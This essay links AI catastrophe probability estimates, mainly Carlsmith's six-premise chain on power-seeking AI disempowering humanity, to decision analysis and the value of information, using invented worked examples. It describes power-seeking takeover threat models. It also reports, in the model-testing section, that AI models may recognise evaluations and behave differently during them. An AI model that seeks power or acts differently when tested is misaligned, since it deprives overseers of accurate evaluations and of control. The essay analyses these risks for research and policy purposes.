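# Premises that move AI catastrophe estimates and premises that change what should be done

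## What a risk estimate contains and what a decision needs

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, either by killing everyone or by permanently taking control of the future away from humanity. They often express this worry as a probability, informally called p(doom). Governments, companies and charitable funders have to choose whether to fund safety research, regulate developers, slow development down, or leave things alone. The probability alone does not determine that choice, because the estimate and the choice rest on premises that only partly overlap. Premises here are claims about the world or about what is valuable.

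### A chain of six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) contains a much-discussed example of such an estimate. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He asked how likely it is that by 2070 AI systems will seize power from humans and so cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. Carlsmith split the question into six premises and estimated the probability of each one, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

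A 2023 essay by Carlsmith uses an example from the researcher Katja Grace to explain how conditional probabilities multiply. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them. Their chance of dying is 80% × 10%, or 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If they pass that point and see no sign, their chance of dying rises to 10%, because the waterfall is now certain and only its size is in doubt.

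The AI chain has the same structure but more steps. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (scientific research, strategy, hacking, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand well enough how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
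| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, yet look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

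Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% covers only power-seeking scenarios that fit all six of his premises. He would have added one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that do not, and he left out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power for themselves.

Carlsmith also treated his estimate as uncertain. In the comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he reported that low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from 0.1% to 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Splitting the argument into premises may make the total too low. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also avoid very high probabilities, in which case every extra premise lowers the total. As a partial check, Carlsmith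 redid the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in six. One commenter on the draft objected that 5% for disaster means 95% confidence in its absence, which seemed far too sure. Another replied that the two are not symmetrical, since most events as specific as this one never happen. They disagreed about what probability to start from before looking at the evidence, which arithmetic cannot settle.

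In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to above 10%. The explanation he later gave does not depend on any news about AI. If the first premise came true, the remaining five implied a risk of only about 8%. He would then be looking at machines that surpass humans in science and strategy while feeling 92% sure that all would be well. He expected instead to be, in his words, "More than 8% scared", and concluded that the original total had been too low.

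Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave the same chain of premises quite different probabilities from Carlsmith's. His *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports the figures they had reached by May 2023. They put the first three premises higher than he did, at 80%, 90% and 58%, and the last three much lower, at 25%, 5% and 40%. Their overall estimate was 1%, although multiplying their six answers gives about 0.2%. So they thought dangerous systems were more likely to arrive than Carlsmith had, but their overall estimate was still well below his.

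A risk estimate can include a value judgment even when it looks like a pure forecast. The sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe, is an odd one to put to forecasters because, as Carlsmith notes, it is substantially a question of ethics. If the superforecasters had given it his 95% instead of their 40%, the product of their answers would have more than doubled without any change in what they expected to happen.

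### What a choice needs besides the number

Carlsmith deliberately left interventions out of the 2021 report and called what to do about the risk "a further question". To answer it, a decision-maker needs to know which options are available, including doing nothing. For each option, they need to know how much of the risk it would remove and what must be given up for it, such as money, staff, or earlier benefits from AI if a rule slows its development. Someone also has to judge how good or bad the outcomes are, compared with one another and with what is given up. For example, how much worse it would be to lose all future generations as well as everyone now alive depends on what one values.

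The usual way to put these together is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units of whatever matters, that its probability is 5%, and that a safety measure priced at 12 units would halve that probability. The expected losses are:

- Do nothing: 5% × 1,000 = 50
- Adopt the measure: 2.5% × 1,000 + 12 = 37

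The measure is the better option. Working that out required the size of the loss, its probability, the share of the risk the measure removes, and the measure's price. A chain of premises like Carlsmith's supplies only the probability.

A decision needs a risk estimate in the strict sense, meaning the probability of an AI catastrophe by a stated date if no further action is taken. Carlsmith's 5% is instead a forecast that includes how people will react. He gave the fourth premise only 65% partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings and developers to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. His 40% on the fifth allows for the possibility that people will bring the problem under control after such damage. Anyone who read the 5% as a reason to drop regulation would be relying on a number that may be low partly because he expected regulation. The difference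 between the two probabilities hardly matters for a single small funder, because everyone else will react in much the same way whatever that funder does, but it could be wide for a large government.

Carlsmith's career shows how much a decision can depend on things other than the probability of catastrophe. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify any company's building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that in a wiser and better coordinated world nobody would be allowed to try. He took the job despite these views. The overall risk is nearly the same whether or not he joins, so it could not decide the matter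 alone. He weighed whether the world is better off with Anthropic in it, whether rivals would build the same systems regardless, how much good he could do by helping to design Claude's character, and what else he might do with his time.

One reader commented that Carlsmith's post amounted to a full justification for refusing the job, and suggested that he lobby for an international treaty instead. Another thought his replies to the objections were stronger than the first reader allowed. They disagreed about the options and their effects, and raising the risk estimate from 10% to 20% would not obviously have led them to agree.

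### Which actions depend on the estimate

If so much of a choice depends on other things, it is fair to ask why anyone should work on refining the probability. Mo Putera raised this question on an online forum in *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, prompted by an Open Philanthropy essay contest on AI. Putera asked which concrete actions most researchers agree depend on p(doom), and how precisely anyone needs to know it. A decision-maker might need to know only whether the risk is above or below some threshold, or might need its order of magnitude (0.1%, 1% or 10%), or something finer.

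An article on AI governance had persuaded Putera that the right strategy depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks) will arrive, and that it is enough to know whether this will be before or after about 2030. Putera could find no comparable guidance for p(doom), so he made up an example. Below 2%, a country might race to build AGI with less concern about accidents; above 10%, it definitely should not race; in between, it would treat racing as a last resort. Nobody seemed to have published such a rule, though Froolow had reworked Carlsmith's chain into concrete advice for funders. Others disagreed about whether precision was worth having at all, and one held that priorities change little anywhere between 1% and 99%.

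Putera used Carlsmith's revision as a test case. The estimate had at least doubled, but Putera could not tell whether this changed any recommendation, or even the conclusion of the 2021 report. That conclusion fits 10% as well as 5%, because Carlsmith writes there that the main point is a "disturbingly substantive" risk of losing control to AI within our lifetimes or our children's, rather than the specific numbers.

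This is a fair observation, but it proves less than it might seem to. The report made no recommendations that could be revised, and a phrase as broad as "disturbingly substantive" will still fit after most changes in the estimate. Whether a doubling matters depends on the option under consideration. In the invented example above, with 1,000 units at stake, a measure that halves the risk saves 25 units at a risk of 5% and 50 at 10%, so it is worth its cost of 12 units either way. A measure that removes only a tenth of the risk saves 5 or 10 units, so it is not worth 12 at either risk. A measure that removes a fifth saves 10 or 20 units, so revising the risk from 5% to 10% would change the choice. Putera anticipated the reply that granularity depends on who is deciding and what the decision is, but complained that nobody had filled in the details.

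Whether an estimate is good enough also depends on its purpose. A lower bound might satisfy a funder deciding on a grant but not a reader trying to learn how dangerous AI is. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft recalled that in 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had given only a lower bound for the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, which was at least 10%, or at least 1% if one wanted to be very safe. The commenter granted that a lower bound is easier to defend and can be enough to justify the actions under discussion. But it also left readers not knowing Karnofsky's actual estimate and likely to fix on the lowest figure.

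A premise can therefore matter to the estimate (estimate sensitivity), to the decision (decision sensitivity), to both or to neither. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise with the superforecasters' 5% lowers his total from about 5% to about 0.6%. Yet a measure that costs one unit and halves the risk is still worth buying, because it now saves about three units. The share of the risk that a measure removes is not among the six premises, so it cannot change the estimate. But whether that share was a half or a tenth settled whether to buy the 12-unit measure at both levels of risk considered earlier.

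## Two ways a premise can matter

Estimate sensitivity and decision sensitivity can come apart almost completely, and an invented example makes this easy to see. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 units and that its probability depends on two premises. Premise A concerns how severe the hazard is: it multiplies the risk by either 0.1 or 1.9, with equal odds. Premise B is that clear warning signs will appear in time, which is as likely to be true as false. Before A's multiplier, the risk is 19% if B is true and 21% if it is false, because people react slightly better to a warning even when nobody has prepared for one. A funder has enough staff for one project and can:

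- do nothing
- act now, which halves the risk and costs 0.2 units
- prepare a response to warning signs, which costs 0.1 units and removes 80% of the risk if the signs appear, but none of it if they do not

### How far a premise moves the estimate

The simplest way to measure estimate sensitivity is to change one premise at a time and record how far the estimate moves. Averaged over B, the risk is 2% if the hazard is mild and 38% if it is severe, so A moves the estimate by 36 percentage points. B moves it by 2 points, from 21% to 19%.

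This method has two weaknesses. The answer can depend on the values assigned to the other premises. For example, B shifts the risk by only 0.2 percentage points if the hazard is mild (2.1% to 1.9%) but by 3.8 points if it is severe (39.9% to 36.1%). The method also ignores how likely each value is, so a premise can look important because of an extreme value that hardly anyone believes.

The variance share deals with both problems by averaging over all the values, weighted by their probabilities. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean. Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke, in *A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, give the formula, which in the terms used here is:

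variance share of a premise X = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the risk, and E[Y | X] is the average risk once X is known. The numerator measures how much that average varies with X, and the denominator measures how much the risk varies in total. Engineers usually call the ratio a first-order Sobol' index.

The four equally likely risks in the example are 1.9%, 2.1%, 36.1% and 39.9%. Their mean is 20% and their variance is 325.81, in squared percentage points. Knowing A gives an average of 2% or 38%, each 18 points from the mean, so the numerator of A's variance share is 18², or 324. Knowing B gives 19% or 21%, each one point from the mean, so B's numerator is 1. Dividing by 325.81 gives variance shares of 99.4% for A and 0.3% for B. The remaining 0.2% or so belongs to neither premise alone, because the size of B's effect depends on A.

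Anyone who wanted a sharper risk estimate should study A and could forget about B.

### Whether a premise changes the choice

Decision sensitivity, by contrast, covers whether the funder's best option changes when the premise changes, how near current beliefs are to the point where it would change, and how much the funder loses by keeping the old option. The MUCM toolkit's *Discussion* of decision uncertainty, part of a guide to analysing computer models, treats uncertainty about an input as irrelevant to the decision if the best decision is the same whatever the input's value.

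The table gives each project's expected gain over doing nothing, which always scores zero. The gain is the reduction in expected loss minus the project's cost.

| What the funder knows | Risk if nobody acts | Act now | Prepare | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither premise | 20% | 9.8 | 7.5 | Act now |
| A: the hazard is mild | 2% | 0.8 | 0.66 | Act now |
| A: the hazard is severe | 38% | 18.8 | 14.34 | Act now |
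| B is true: signs will appear | 19% | 9.3 | 15.1 | Prepare |
| B is false: no signs | 21% | 10.3 | −0.1 | Act now |

To take one entry, if B is true, the expected loss is 19 units. Preparing reduces that loss by 80%, or 15.2 units, but takes 0.1 units to carry out, so its net benefit is 15.1 units.

Premise A accounts for nearly all the spread in the risk but never changes the choice, because it scales the benefit of both projects by the same proportion. Acting now removes half of the risk, while preparing removes 38% of it on average because it works only when the signs appear. Acting now is therefore the better choice whether the hazard is mild or severe. The ranking would change only if the risk were so small that the 0.1-unit difference in cost outweighed the difference in benefit.

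B hardly affects the risk, but it determines whether preparing removes most of the danger or none of it. If the signs are coming, a funder who acts now gains 9.3 units, 5.8 fewer than the 15.1 they could have gained by preparing. Preparing becomes better than acting now once the probability of B passes about 64%.

Premises like A occur in real models. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, describe the search for a place to bury Switzerland's nuclear waste. One criterion for choosing among the three candidate sites was erosion, which the modellers assessed as the probability that the repository would lie exposed within a million years. The rate of rock uplift had a large variance share at every site, and faster uplift made exposure more likely at all three. But the site called Nördlich Lägern had the lowest probability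 of exposure at every rate of uplift, so learning the true rate could not change which site was best on erosion. The same was true of every other uncertain factor in the model. The analysis ignored differences in cost and considered only one of the 13 criteria, so it does not show that further geological research was pointless.

Oakley (2009), in *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models*, warns that uncertainty measured by variance may not be the same as uncertainty about the best decision, so variance-based measures can misstate how important an input is.

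### When a change of option matters little

The decision analysts James Felli and Gordon Hazen argued that how much a premise matters depends on how much better the new decision would be, as well as on how likely the premise is to change the decision. In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1998), they examined the methods that medical researchers used to test their treatment recommendations. Some methods checked how near a value lay to the threshold at which another treatment would become best, and newer ones used probabilities. Felli and Hazen objected that all of them considered only the likelihood of a change. The improvement from changing the decision is often small, so these methods can greatly exaggerate how sensitive a decision is.

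A small change to the invented example shows the problem. Suppose the funder finds more staff and can both act now and prepare, and that a prepared response, if the signs appear, removes 80% of whatever risk is left after acting now. Doing both costs 0.3 units and gains 13.5 on average, so it becomes the best option. If B is true, doing both gains 16.8 and is still best. If B is false, it gains 10.2, while acting now alone gains 10.3. B therefore still changes the best option half the time. But in this version, a funder who chooses wrongly loses only 0.1 units, the cost of the useless preparation, instead of 5.8. A method that counts changes of option would give 50% in both cases.

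Felli and Hazen proposed multiplying the probability that the decision would change by the average loss from failing to change it. The result is the expected value of perfect information. For B, this value falls from 2.9 units to 0.05 when the funder can do both projects.

Felli and Hazen's follow-up paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999), applied the idea to a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected benefit of 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival (weeks in poor health count for less than a full week). Using conventional methods, the original analysts had judged the choice sensitive to five of their inputs, one of them strongly. Felli and Hazen estimated that learning the exact value of any one of the five would be worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most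 valuable input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which was not among the five. Learning all the inputs at once would have been worth about six weeks.

Those figures depend on probability distributions that Felli and Hazen chose themselves, using ranges and remarks in the original article. A patient might also think nine days well worth having, and Felli and Hazen accept that the decision-maker decides what counts as significant. People can therefore disagree about whether this particular choice was sensitive, but it is still a mistake to count changes without asking what they are worth.

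Two inputs can be almost equally likely to change a decision but differ in how much they are worth learning. Straub and colleagues give an artificial example with three protection systems to choose from. Learning the typical load on the system would change the choice with probability 0.37 and is worth €336,000. Learning the strength of the cheapest system would change it with probability 0.36 and is worth €459,000. They still recommend reporting the probability of a change alongside the value, because it is easier to explain and because decision-makers are more willing to live with an uncertainty that is unlikely to alter their choice. The probability is also a reasonable first filter, since a premise that cannot change the best option cannot cause a loss through a wrong choice.

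### Four combinations, with AI examples

A premise can be high or low on each kind of sensitivity. The table below gives an AI example of each combination, mostly from Carlsmith's chain of six premises, whose probabilities multiply to a risk of 5.1%. For simplicity, the table treats that figure as the risk if no further action is taken, although Carlsmith's forecast allows for people's reactions. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 units, as in the earlier calculations with his figures, and the alternative in each row is to do nothing. The measures and their prices are invented.

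| Effect on estimate / on choice | Premise | Risk estimate | Measure on offer | Expected saving and choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build (false or true) | 0% or 12.8% | Removes a fifth of the risk for 12 units | 0 or 25.7 units: reject if false, buy if true |
| High / low | Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage (25% or 65% likely) | 2.0% or 5.1% | Removes half of the risk for 1 unit | 9.9 or 25.7 units: buy either way |
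| Low / high | Inspectors could detect a secret training run that broke a treaty (false or true) | 5.1% either way | A treaty that removes half of the risk if inspection works, for 12 units | 0 or 25.7 units: reject if false, sign if true |
| Low / low | Permanent disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe (90% or 100% likely) | 4.9% or 5.4% | Removes half of the risk for 12 units | 24.3 or 27.0 units: buy either way |

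The 0% in the top row covers only catastrophes that fit all six of Carlsmith's premises. The two values in the second row are the superforecasters' probability and Carlsmith's own.

The treaty premise doesn't affect the estimate because, without a treaty, the inspectors have nothing to enforce. A researcher working on the risk estimate might never need to think about inspection, but a diplomat deciding whether to negotiate a treaty could hardly avoid it.

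A premise is decision-relevant only relative to a particular set of options. If the measure in the second row cost 12 units instead of 1, it would be worth buying at Carlsmith's probability, where it saves 25.7 units, but not at the superforecasters', where it saves 9.9. The premise about trillion-dollar damage would then be high on both kinds of sensitivity, although neither the premise nor its effect on the risk had changed.

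Whether a premise matters also depends on which probabilities are in dispute. The bottom row compares 90% with 100%, but the superforecasters gave that premise 40%. At 40%, the risk estimate falls to 2.2% and the measure saves only 10.8 units, less than its price. People who agree closely about a premise can leave it out of their argument over what to do, but someone outside the group may have good reason to raise it.

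### How the options change what matters

Straub and colleagues also used an interim version of a risk model to study a hypothetical decision about whether to build a proposed flood basin on the Danube in Bavaria. One uncertain factor, the ratio of indirect to direct flood damage, had a variance share of 34%, and learning it before deciding was worth up to €215,000. That calculation discounted future benefits by 2% a year, which gave the basin an expected net benefit of €6.8 million. At a discount rate of 1%, protection in later decades counted for more, and the expected net benefit rose to €27.7 million. The variance share stayed at 34%, but learning the ratio was now worth practically nothing, because no plausible ratio would make the basin a bad investment.

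The discount rate is partly a judgment about how much future benefits matter. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about the river, and on how much each contributes to the spread in the estimate, but disagree about whether one of those facts was worth investigating before they decided.

The effectiveness of the options matters just as much, as work on the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa shows. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) ran 37 published models of the disease in a simulated population of 10,000. With no intervention, projected cases ranged from 184 to 9,887. Disagreement of this sort had led people to question whether the models were useful. The team then compared five interventions, assuming that each changed the relevant rate by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals ranked first in 22 models and in the top two in 29. Reducing transmission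 in the community ranked in the top two in 33.

Li and colleagues calculated that knowing which model was right would reduce the expected number of cases by 11%. Resolving the debate over how large the epidemic would be, which had received most of the attention, would achieve only 12% of that reduction. Another 82% would come from settling the structure of the model, such as whether hospitals and funerals need to be represented separately.

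People with very different risk estimates may therefore still be able to agree on what to do, but the agreement here depended partly on giving every intervention the same 30% effect. When Li and colleagues raised the effect of reducing community transmission to 50% and held the others at 30%, it became the best option in 32 of the 37 models. A later study, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, also treated the effectiveness of interventions as uncertain and added budgets and costs. The ranking depended on the disease, the effectiveness of the interventions and the money available, and the right information could cut the expected number of cases by more than half. Agreement about the best measure is therefore weaker evidence when the analyst has fixed in advance how well each measure works. The same caution applies to AI policy,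 where we know little about the effects of most measures.

The variance share is still a valid measure, but for a different decision problem, in which the options are the numbers a forecaster could report. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, show that the variance measure equals the value of information for a forecaster whose penalty is the square of the error. In the invented example, such a forecaster would report 20% without knowing either premise, and would change the report to 2% or 38% after learning whether A is true. Learning A would remove 99.4% of the expected penalty, while learning B would remove 0.3%. The funder, with the same beliefs but different options, would gain nothing from learning A alone and would want to know about B.

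## What it is worth to learn whether a premise is true

In the invented example, B is the premise that clear warning signs will appear in time. A funder who learns that B is true before choosing will prepare and gain 15.1 units, and one who learns that it is false will act now and gain 10.3. The two answers are equally likely, so the average gain is 12.7 units, compared with 9.8 for acting now without asking. Learning whether B is true is therefore worth 2.9 units, and the funder should be willing to give up anything less than that to find out.

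Learning A, the severity of the hazard, is worth nothing, because the funder would act now whatever the answer.

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the term differently, to mean how far an answer would move a forecast on average, regardless of what anyone does with the answer.

### The formulas

The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, according to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer defined the expected value of perfect information in 1961 as the price of such information, according to *The value of perfect information for the problem* (Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano, 2024). Ronald Howard's 1966 paper on the subject introduced the term "clairvoyance" for it.

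Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the modern formulas. Let d be an option, θ the truth about all the premises together, and V(d, θ) the net benefit of d if θ is true. Then:

value of learning everything = E[max V(d, θ)] − max E[V(d, θ)]

value of learning premise X = E[max E[V(d, θ) | X]] − max E[V(d, θ)]

E is an average weighted by probability, and max is the value of the best option. The term after the minus sign is the value of choosing now, found by averaging each option's value over everything unknown and taking the highest average. The term before it is the value of choosing after learning the answer, found by taking the value of the best option for each possible answer and then averaging over the answers.

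The invented example has four combinations of A and B. The best option in each gains 1.42, 0.85, 28.78 and 19.75 units, which again average 12.7. Learning both is therefore worth 2.9 units, the same as learning B alone, so a funder who already knows B should pay nothing to learn whether A is true.

These formulas require a scale for gains and losses on which, as MUCM's *Decision-based Sensitivity Analysis* explains, a sure loss of 1 is as bad as a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 2.

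Real models have too many premises to do this by hand. The University of Sheffield's *SAVI* (2025), an online tool for medical decisions, estimates the values from simulation output. The user runs a model many times, drawing every premise at random each time, and uploads the draws with the costs and benefits of each option. For each option, the software fits a curve of average net benefit against one premise. It takes the highest curve at each value of the premise, averages those heights, and subtracts the average for the option that is best overall. If the same option's curve is highest everywhere, learning the premise is worth nothing.

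Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano argue that the standard formula can put an absurd value on information when a decision will be made only once. Many decisions about AI catastrophe are like this. In their textbook example, a company owns land with a one in four chance of holding oil. It can sell the land for $90,000, or drill for $100,000 and take in $800,000 if there is oil. Drilling has the higher expected profit, at $100,000. Knowing in advance whether there is oil would raise the expected profit to $242,500, so the formula values that knowledge at $142,500. They object that this is more than the cost of drilling, which would itself settle the question, and they propose a limit of $90,000.

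The comparison with drilling is misleading, because a company that drills and finds nothing has also lost the chance to sell. Suppose the company pays the full $142,500 and learns that the land is dry. It then sells the land and loses $52,500 overall, whereas it would have lost $100,000 by drilling. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano acknowledge the lost sale but doubt that it justifies the price. A manager who strongly dislikes risk might refuse to pay, but would probably have sold the land rather than drilled.

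### Why the value is never negative

Free information never has a negative expected value. A funder can always ignore the answer and choose what they would have chosen without it, which does exactly as well, on average, as not asking. Picking the best option after each answer must do at least as well as that. Skyrms sets out the proof, which I. J. Good published in 1967. The information is worth nothing if the same option is best after every possible answer.

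A quick way to test a proposed research project is to list its possible findings and what the decision-maker would do after each one. If the action is the same for every finding, the project is worth nothing to that decision, no matter how much more precise it would make the risk estimate.

The value of learning B also depends on what the funder already believes. At a 10% probability that the signs will appear, it is worth 0.58 units, because the answer will probably be no and the funder already plans to act now. At 90% it is worth 1.04. The value peaks at 3.72 when the probability is about 64%, because preparing and acting now are then equally good.

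This can mislead a funder who has only a range of probabilities. Iskandar proves that the value of perfect information is always lowest at one end of such a range, but may be highest inside it. A funder who put the probability of B between 10% and 90%, and checked only those two figures, would conclude that learning whether B is true was worth at most about one unit.

Skyrms lists the assumptions of Good's theorem. Finding out must not change the thing in question. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, for example, uses up the match. The decision-maker must also expect to interpret the evidence correctly and then choose the best option. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, a rival account of rational choice that treats one's own choice as evidence about the world.

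The guarantee can also fail when other people react to the information. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that it breaks down in games where a player's actions alter the probabilities of the states they face. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) describes economies in which more precise information makes collapse more likely because people act on it in ways that cause the collapse, as in a bank run. Something similar could happen if a government published evidence that a dangerous AI capability was within reach and its rivals then raced to build it. The government might benefit from having this evidence but be harmed by its rivals having it too.

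Free information may also harm people whose beliefs are ranges rather than single probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for them under the plausible decision rules. The result depends on how they handle a sequence of choices, which is controversial. Iskandar lets the decision-maker commit in advance to a plan covering every possible answer. One available plan is then to ignore the answer, so the information cannot do harm.

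### Studies that can be wrong

Research seldom settles a question. The value of an imperfect study can be calculated by putting the study's result in place of the premise X in the second formula, then subtracting the study's cost.

Suppose a study of B gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. If it finds that signs will appear, the probability of B rises from 50% to 80%. Preparing then gains 12.06 units on average, compared with 9.5 for acting now, so the funder prepares. If the study finds that signs will not appear, the probability falls to 20% and the funder acts now, for an average gain of 10.1. The two findings are equally likely, so the overall average is 11.08, which is 1.28 units more than the funder could expect without the study.

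A study with 60% accuracy is worth nothing to the funder, because no finding would change the funder's decision. Even the finding that most favors B raises its probability only to 60%, and preparing doesn't become the better option until 64%.

| Accuracy of the study | Probability of B after a positive finding | Value (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.28 |
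| 90% | 90% | 2.09 |
| 100% | 100% | 2.90 |

A study of whether a premise is true can never be worth more than knowing the answer for certain, a general result that appears in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (2026). The funder can therefore reject any study of B that costs more than 2.9 units without looking at its design.

A study's value depends on which errors it makes as well as how often it is right. A funder who wrongly believes the signs are coming prepares for them, and ends up 10.4 units worse off than if they had acted now. A funder who wrongly believes they are not coming acts now, and ends up 5.8 units worse off than if they had prepared. A study that never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of the cases in which signs will appear is right 80% of the time and worth 1.74 units. With the same accuracy, it would be worth 1.28 units if its errors were split evenly between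 the two kinds, and 0.82 if they were all false alarms.

### Tests of AI models

Developers already run studies of this kind on their own products. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on evaluations, which are standardised tests of what a model can do. Some evaluations test for dangerous skills, such as helping with cyberattacks. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends designing evaluations around the decision they will inform.

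Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 12% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Releasing the model gains 10 units if it lacks the capability and loses 100 if it has it, while withholding it scores zero. Releasing it untested would lose 3.2 units on average, so the developer would withhold it. If a test detects the capability 80% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm, releasing the model only if it passes would gain 6.4 units on average, so the test is worth 6.4 units. If the detection rate were only 20%, the same policy would lose 0.8 units on average. The developer should then withhold the model whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing.

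The developer may not know which kind of test they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models are increasingly likely to recognise some tasks as tests and to behave differently in them than they would in use. A developer who believes that the detection rate is 80% when it is 20% will release a model that passes. On average they lose 0.8 units, which is worse than having no test. Good's theorem still holds, because it concerns expected value by the decision-maker's own beliefs, but it does not guarantee a benefit to someone whose beliefs about the test are wrong. Research into whether models hide their abilities can therefore be very valuable even if it never measures a dangerous capability directly.

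A good test is also of no use if nobody acts on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that other priorities may override accurate results. If a developer will release the model whatever the test shows, the test can't change that decision, though a regulator or a customer might still use the result.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies deciding which trials of AI systems to fund. The value of perfect information sets an upper limit on what a trial's information could be worth, and the analyst then estimates what the particular trial could teach, given the number of cases and how much they vary. A trial that records a system's errors but not its benefits is given no value for learning about benefits, though the company may still fund it to learn about risk if it states that reason. Otherwise, the company rejects any trial that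 costs more than its information is worth. These are commercial decisions with modest stakes, but a funder of AI safety research could ask applicants the same questions.

### Why the values do not add up

Suppose a project has two independent safeguards, and each is as likely to work as to fail. Going ahead gains 1 unit if at least one works and loses 0.8 units if both fail. Not going ahead gains and loses nothing. The expected gain from going ahead is 0.55 units.

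Learning about one safeguard alone is worth nothing, because going ahead is the better choice whether or not it works. If it works, going ahead is certain to produce a gain. If it fails, the other still has an even chance of working, so going ahead gains 0.1 units on average. But someone who knew about both could stop in the one case out of four in which both fail, and avoid a loss of 0.8 units. Learning about both is therefore worth 0.2 units. An analyst who valued the premises one at a time and dropped those worth zero would drop both and miss this value.

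When premises are independent, the variance of an estimate divides into a part for each premise and parts for their combined effects. MUCM points out that the value of information has no such breakdown. SAVI can estimate the value of information for groups of premises as well as single ones, which helps because one piece of research often bears on several.

The values of studies of the same premise do not add up either. If two studies of B are each 60% accurate and their errors are independent, either one alone is worth nothing. Together they are worth 0.21 units, because when both find that signs will appear, the probability of B rises to 69%, which is enough to change the choice. At 80% accuracy, one study is worth 1.28 units and two are worth 1.65, so the second adds only 0.37. Whether to fund a study can therefore depend on which others are already under way.

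### Waiting for the answer

All these figures assume that the answer arrives before the funder has to choose and that waiting for it does no harm. If waiting reduces the net benefit of whatever the funder eventually does, learning whether B is true is worthwhile only if 12.7 × (1 − loss) is more than 9.8, a loss of less than about 23%. Suppose each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining benefit. Waiting two years for the answer leaves 10.3 units, which is still more than 9.8, but waiting three years leaves only 9.3. For the study with 80% accuracy, the loss must be less than about 12%.

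Waiting also makes sense only if acting now rules out a better option later. If the funder could start acting, learn about B, and then move the staff to preparing with no loss beyond the 0.2 units already spent, starting immediately would gain 12.6 units on average. Waiting would then be better only if the delay lost less than 1%.

Economists have studied this combination of irreversibility and learning since a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. In a later restatement, Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody learns how valuable the land is in either state until the second period. An owner who preserves the land now can still choose then, but one who develops it cannot. The extra value of preserving it now, called the option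 value, is:

option value = E[max(V_develop, V_preserve)] − max(E[V_develop], E[V_preserve])

where both values are those of the second period. This is the formula for learning everything, on the condition that the owner has not yet developed the land. Fisher shows that it is equivalent to the value that investment theorists give to the right to postpone a project. Being able to wait is worth something only if waiting teaches the owner something, and the lesson is worth something only if the owner can still act on it.

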